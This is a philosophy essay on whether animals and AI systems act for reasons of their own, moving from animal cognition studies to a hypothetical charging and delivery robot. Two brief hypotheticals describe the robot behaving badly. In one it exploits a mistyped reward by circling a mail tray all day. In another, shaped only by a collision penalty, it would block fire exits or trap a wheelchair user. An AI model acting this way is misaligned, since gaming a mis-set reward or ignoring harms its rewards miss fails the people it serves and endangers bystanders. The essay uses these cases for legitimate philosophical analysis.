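In *Making sense of animals*, the philosopher Susan Hurley rejects the view that acting for a reason requires understanding it as one. She argues that an animal can have "islands of practical rationality", meaning reasons that guide it in one kind of situation but not in others with the same logical structure. For example, a monkey might see that A dominates B and that B dominates C, and treat A as dominant over C without ever having seen the two together. The same monkey might be unable to work out that one tree has more fruit than another by comparing each with a third.

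For such reasons to be the animal's own, Hurley sets two conditions:

- **Holism**: the animal can pursue the same end by different means and use the same means for different ends, depending on what it perceives.
- **The possibility of mistake**: there is a difference between choosing the wrong means to one end and choosing the right means to another.

One of her illustrations is an experiment by Sarah Boysen with a chimpanzee called Sheba. When Sheba pointed to one of two dishes of sweets, another chimpanzee got the sweets in that dish and Sheba got those in the other. She would have got more by pointing to the smaller amount, but she kept pointing to the larger one. Boysen then replaced the sweets with the numerals 1 to 4, which Sheba had already learned to use. Without further training, Sheba began to choose the smaller numeral and so got more sweets. When Boysen brought back the real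 sweets, Sheba went back to pointing at the larger amount.

Sheba may have known all along what she should do but been unable to stop herself from pointing at the sweets. Hurley thinks a later experiment with five chimpanzees counts against this. In some trials, one dish held sweets and the other a numeral. If self-control were the problem, the sweets should have been especially hard to resist in these trials, because a numeral isn't tempting. Yet three of the chimpanzees did as well with these mixed pairs as with two numerals. The other two performed at chance, one because it favoured the sweets and the other because it favoured the numerals. Five animals are too few to settle the matter, and Hurley says her argument doesn't depend on it. She wants to show what it would be like to have a reason in one context and be unable to use it in another.

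People can also solve a problem about one subject and fail at a similar one about another. In Peter Wason's test, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, one has to turn over the D and the 7, but some 90 to 95% of people choose a different set of cards. People do much better when the rule is that anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement, and the task is to catch cheats. We don't take their failure with letters and numbers to show that they aren't acting for reasons when they catch cheats.

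Hurley finds it harder to show that animals can make mistakes of the right kind. A thermostat adjusts its output to reach a target, but its dispositions alone don't determine whether it is pursuing one target badly or another one well. She suggests that it helps to add internal complexity, such as a "forward model" that predicts the results of different outputs before the system produces any of them, and a history, such as evolution, that gives the system functions it can fail to fulfil. She thinks the two together are probably enough but admits she has no conclusive argument. She points out that general concepts don't make the problem easier. If a person draws the right conclusion about dominance but not about fruit, we can still ask whether they have misapplied a general rule or correctly followed a rule that covers only social matters.

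The charging robot has a good claim to meet both conditions. It can go left for the fast charger or to inspect the door, and if someone moved the charger to the right-hand passage and the robot learned of this, it would go right. Suppose someone removes the charger overnight and the robot goes left as usual. It is more accurate to say that the robot has failed to reach a charger than that it has succeeded in visiting the left passage, because training shaped its predictions and its search so that it would reach places that give reward. Hurley has living creatures in mind, but a history of training can also supply functions. She adds that an agent that simulates alternatives to plan must keep track of what is simulated and what is real. The robot does this, since it can predict a closed door without treating the door in front of it as closed.

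Hurley's approach applies less well to robots in another respect. She thinks that rationality depends on what an agent can do, whatever its internal design, and she dismisses worries about lookup tables as irrelevant to biology. But engineers could build a robot that runs on a lookup table if its context were narrow enough, so for a machine we should also check that it really is recombining its means and ends.

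### Testing for reflection

Some philosophers accept that responding to reasons as reasons is a special achievement but think animals may be capable of it. Melis and Monsó (2023), in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, distinguish reflective from unreflective responses to reasons for belief. Their test for reflection, as Niederl and Virányi explain, relies on evidence that undermines other evidence. Suppose Amy says that it is raining. If you look outside and see that it isn't, you have evidence against what she said. If you learn instead that Amy is unreliable, that isn't evidence about whether it is raining, but it makes her statement weaker evidence of rain. Melis and Monsó argue that responding to this second kind of information requires assessing how much evidence supports a belief.

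In one study, a person pointed dogs to the container with food in it, then sometimes pointed to an empty one, and finally became reliable again. In the last phase, the dogs tended to ignore this person's pointing but follow a new person's. They may have judged the first person to be unreliable, but Niederl and Virányi object that the dogs had repeatedly followed this person to an empty container and could simply have stopped associating that person's pointing with food. They think every study of this design has the same problem, because the animal learns that a source is unreliable through many disappointments of its own. They suggest, among other things, letting animals learn about an unreliable source from others.

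Such a test is easy to set up for a robot. When the charging robot saw the warning light on at the fork, its probability for a closed door rose from 0.10 to 0.47, so it went right. Now suppose that the robot's model allows for a faulty light, and that before the light has ever misled it, a trustworthy message arrives saying that the light is stuck on. The light would then be on whether the door was open or closed, so the probability of a closed door is

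(0.10 × 1) / (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.10

Going left is worth 9 points again, and the robot goes left. The message reduced the light's value as evidence but gave no information about the door, and the robot responded correctly the first time.

Melis and Monsó seem committed to saying that this robot responds to reasons as reasons. Many people will find it more natural to say that it has merely taken one more fact into account, that the light is broken. If they are right, responding to such evidence doesn't require thinking about reasons, and a dog that passed an improved version of the test wouldn't have shown that it was reflecting either. Keeping the modest reading of what it is to recognise a reason avoids this conclusion, but it also means that a fairly simple planner can recognise reasons.

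### Whose reasons are they?

One may still suspect that a robot's reasons aren't really its own. Keil points out that humans and animals, unlike artefacts, have needs, live and die, and have to be flexible to stay alive. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI systems are agents at all. Their model of a simple agent is a bacterium that constantly adjusts to its surroundings to survive. They argue that AI systems pursue objectives that somebody else has specified and can't adapt to the world as an organism does.

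The claim about adaptation is too sweeping, since Domberg and Schildbach's four-legged robot learned to walk steadily again after they slowed three of its motors. A bacterium doesn't choose its goal of survival any more than the charging robot chooses its rewards. The difference must be that survival is good *for the bacterium*, while a flat battery is bad only for the people waiting for their mail. This may well matter to whether anything is at stake for the robot, but it is less clear why it should matter to whether the robot acts for reasons. People act for reasons that have nothing to do with their own needs, as when someone spends an afternoon finishing a crossword because only two clues are left.

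A more specific objection is that the reasons belong to the designer. The engineers gave the fast charger 10 points because a charged robot delivers more mail, so perhaps they have a reason for the robot to go left and the robot only carries it out. But suppose an engineer means to give the robot 1 point for passing the mail tray and types 100 by mistake. The robot passes the tray, turns round and passes it again, all day. Nobody at the company sees anything in favour of this. If the robot circles for the reason that the tray is there, that reason is the robot's own, since the engineers don't share it. One can still deny that the robot has any reason, but that is a different objection from saying the reason belongs to the designer.

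Even when all goes well, the engineers' reasons and the robot's would differ. The engineers may never have heard of the door, but the robot learned how often it is open by trying it, and what it learned is part of what makes it go left.

Comparisons with evolution only partly answer the designer objection. Evolution gave us a taste for sugar but had no reasons for doing so, so our reasons for eating cake can only be our own. A designer does have reasons, as parents do, which makes upbringing a closer comparison. A father may teach his daughter to love the piano because he hopes she will become famous. If she practises tonight because she can't yet play a passage, she is acting for her own reason, not her father's.

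Unlike the robot, the daughter may come to wonder whether she wants to go on playing, weigh it against other things she cares about, and give it up. The robot can learn that a charger is worth less than it had estimated, but it can't ask whether it should care about chargers. Formosa and colleagues compare current AI systems to people whose values were imposed on them by an oppressive upbringing and who lack the means to question those values. The comparison is good, but it supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. Someone with such an upbringing may not be fully autonomous, but she still closes the window because it is raining. If the robot is like her, it lacks autonomy but might still act for reasons.

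### Reasons for smoke detectors

Watkins uses the smoke detector and the Venus flytrap to attack the standard view that only agents have normative reasons, which may imply that there can't be any reasons for an artefact to do one thing rather than another. Watkins thinks such cases cause serious trouble for theories that explain normative reasons in terms of good practical reasoning. For instance, Paakkunainen (2017) argues in *Can There Be Government House Reasons for Action?* that normative reasons are premises in good practical reasoning, but a flytrap doesn't reason at all. Such cases also conflict with Bernard Williams's claim, which Sinclair (2016) discusses in *On the Connection between Normative Reasons and the Possibility of Acting*, that someone has a normative reason to do something only if they could do it for that reason.

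One could reply that, since detectors can't reason, the smoke is only a reason for *us* to want the detector to sound. That may be the simpler description of the detector, but it works less well for the flytrap, which nobody designed and which closes for its own benefit.

But even if Watkins is right, the detector doesn't sound *for* the reason that there is smoke, although the smoke both counts in favour of the alarm and causes it. The detector would sound even if the building were empty and the alarm could help nobody, because nothing in it connects the noise with getting people out. It can't get them out by other means, or use what it has registered about the smoke for anything else. It therefore fails even Glock's and Hurley's tests, which are much easier to pass than Korsgaard's. The model-free delivery robot is in much the same position when it turns right and the corridor really is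 blocked. There may be a reason for it to turn right, and it does what that reason favours, but it has no state that represents the blockage and could be used for another purpose.

Someone who thinks that planners act for reasons can still use Watkins's argument to answer the objection that nothing ever counts in favour of what an artefact does, so planners couldn't act for reasons.

### Moral reasons

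So far the reasons have been practical, about doors and chargers. Suppose the delivery robot finds a man lying on the floor of the right-hand corridor. The fact that he is in the way is a practical reason to take the other route, and the fact that he might be hurt is a moral reason to call for help. A robot that represents him only as an obstruction could respond very well to the practical reason and not at all to the moral one.

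*Decision-makers without Reasons*, Graff's 2026 doctoral thesis, argues that AI systems have no moral reasons, and won't in the foreseeable future, because they don't share our "form of life", Wittgenstein's term for the common ways of living that give our words and practices their sense. Graff thinks such systems could still be "functionally moral" in limited domains, meaning that they respond to the morally important features of a situation. But he thinks we can't rely on this more widely, because nobody has managed to write down rules for noticing what matters morally. For example, engineers could train the delivery robot to call for help whenever it sees someone on the floor. It might then call an ambulance for people lying down in a yoga class, and ignore a man who is sitting upright but struggling to breathe.

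Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, reaches a similar verdict on today's systems with a different argument. Semler argues that language models and reinforcement learning systems lack mental states and so can't act intentionally, and that they are barely responsive to moral reasons and have no moral understanding. The first claim is hard to accept for every such system. The Sokoban network has internal states that represent where boxes will go and guide its moves, which is at least part of what a realist about mental states would look for. The second claim doesn't depend on the first, because a planner could act for practical reasons without understanding what is bad about hurting someone.

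IAI's *Can animals be moral?* argues that describing oneself in moral terms is neither necessary nor sufficient for acting morally. People can sincerely describe their motives as moral when their actual motives are quite different. Schrynemakers (2022) argues in *Animal Morality* that animals can act morally out of emotions such as concern, without being aware of their reasons as reasons. If this is right, acting morally doesn't require reflection, but a robot without emotions would need some other way of responding to what matters.

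A penalty for collisions does not obviously make a robot responsive to harm. Suppose the delivery robot loses 50 points whenever it bumps into someone, and slows down near people as a result. If it would still block a fire exit, trap a wheelchair user in a corner or take someone's crutches, because it loses no points for these, then it is responding to collisions and not to harm. We could test this by putting the robot in situations that its rewards don't cover.

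### Responsibility and moral consideration

Acting for a reason doesn't by itself make an agent morally responsible. Formosa and colleagues give the example of a bear that steals food from campers. It acts purposefully, but nobody thinks it deserves blame, because it can't know that stealing is wrong. Semler allows for an intermediate case, in which an agent's actions are morally wrong but the agent isn't responsible for them. *In praise of animals* considers a view more generous than most, that an agent deserves praise when the reasons that explain its action also make the action right. The paper argues that some animals would then deserve praise, and acknowledges that one could reject the view for this reason.

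The demanding view is much more convincing as an account of responsibility than as an account of acting for reasons. We blame people partly because they could have considered whether their actions were justified, and we expect them to answer for those actions. The bear and the charging robot can't do either, even if the bear raids the tent because there is food in it and the robot goes left because there is a charger there.

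Being owed moral consideration is different from being able to act for reasons. A newborn baby is owed a great deal but can't yet act for reasons in any demanding sense. Conversely, Formosa and colleagues think that only conscious beings are owed consideration for their own sake, but that a future AI system without consciousness might be a limited kind of moral agent. Semler also argues that moral agency doesn't require consciousness. Some philosophers think that being an agent is enough to give a being moral claims on us. Others would ask whether anything can go well or badly for it, and we can't learn that from the charging robot's search, however good its reason for turning left.
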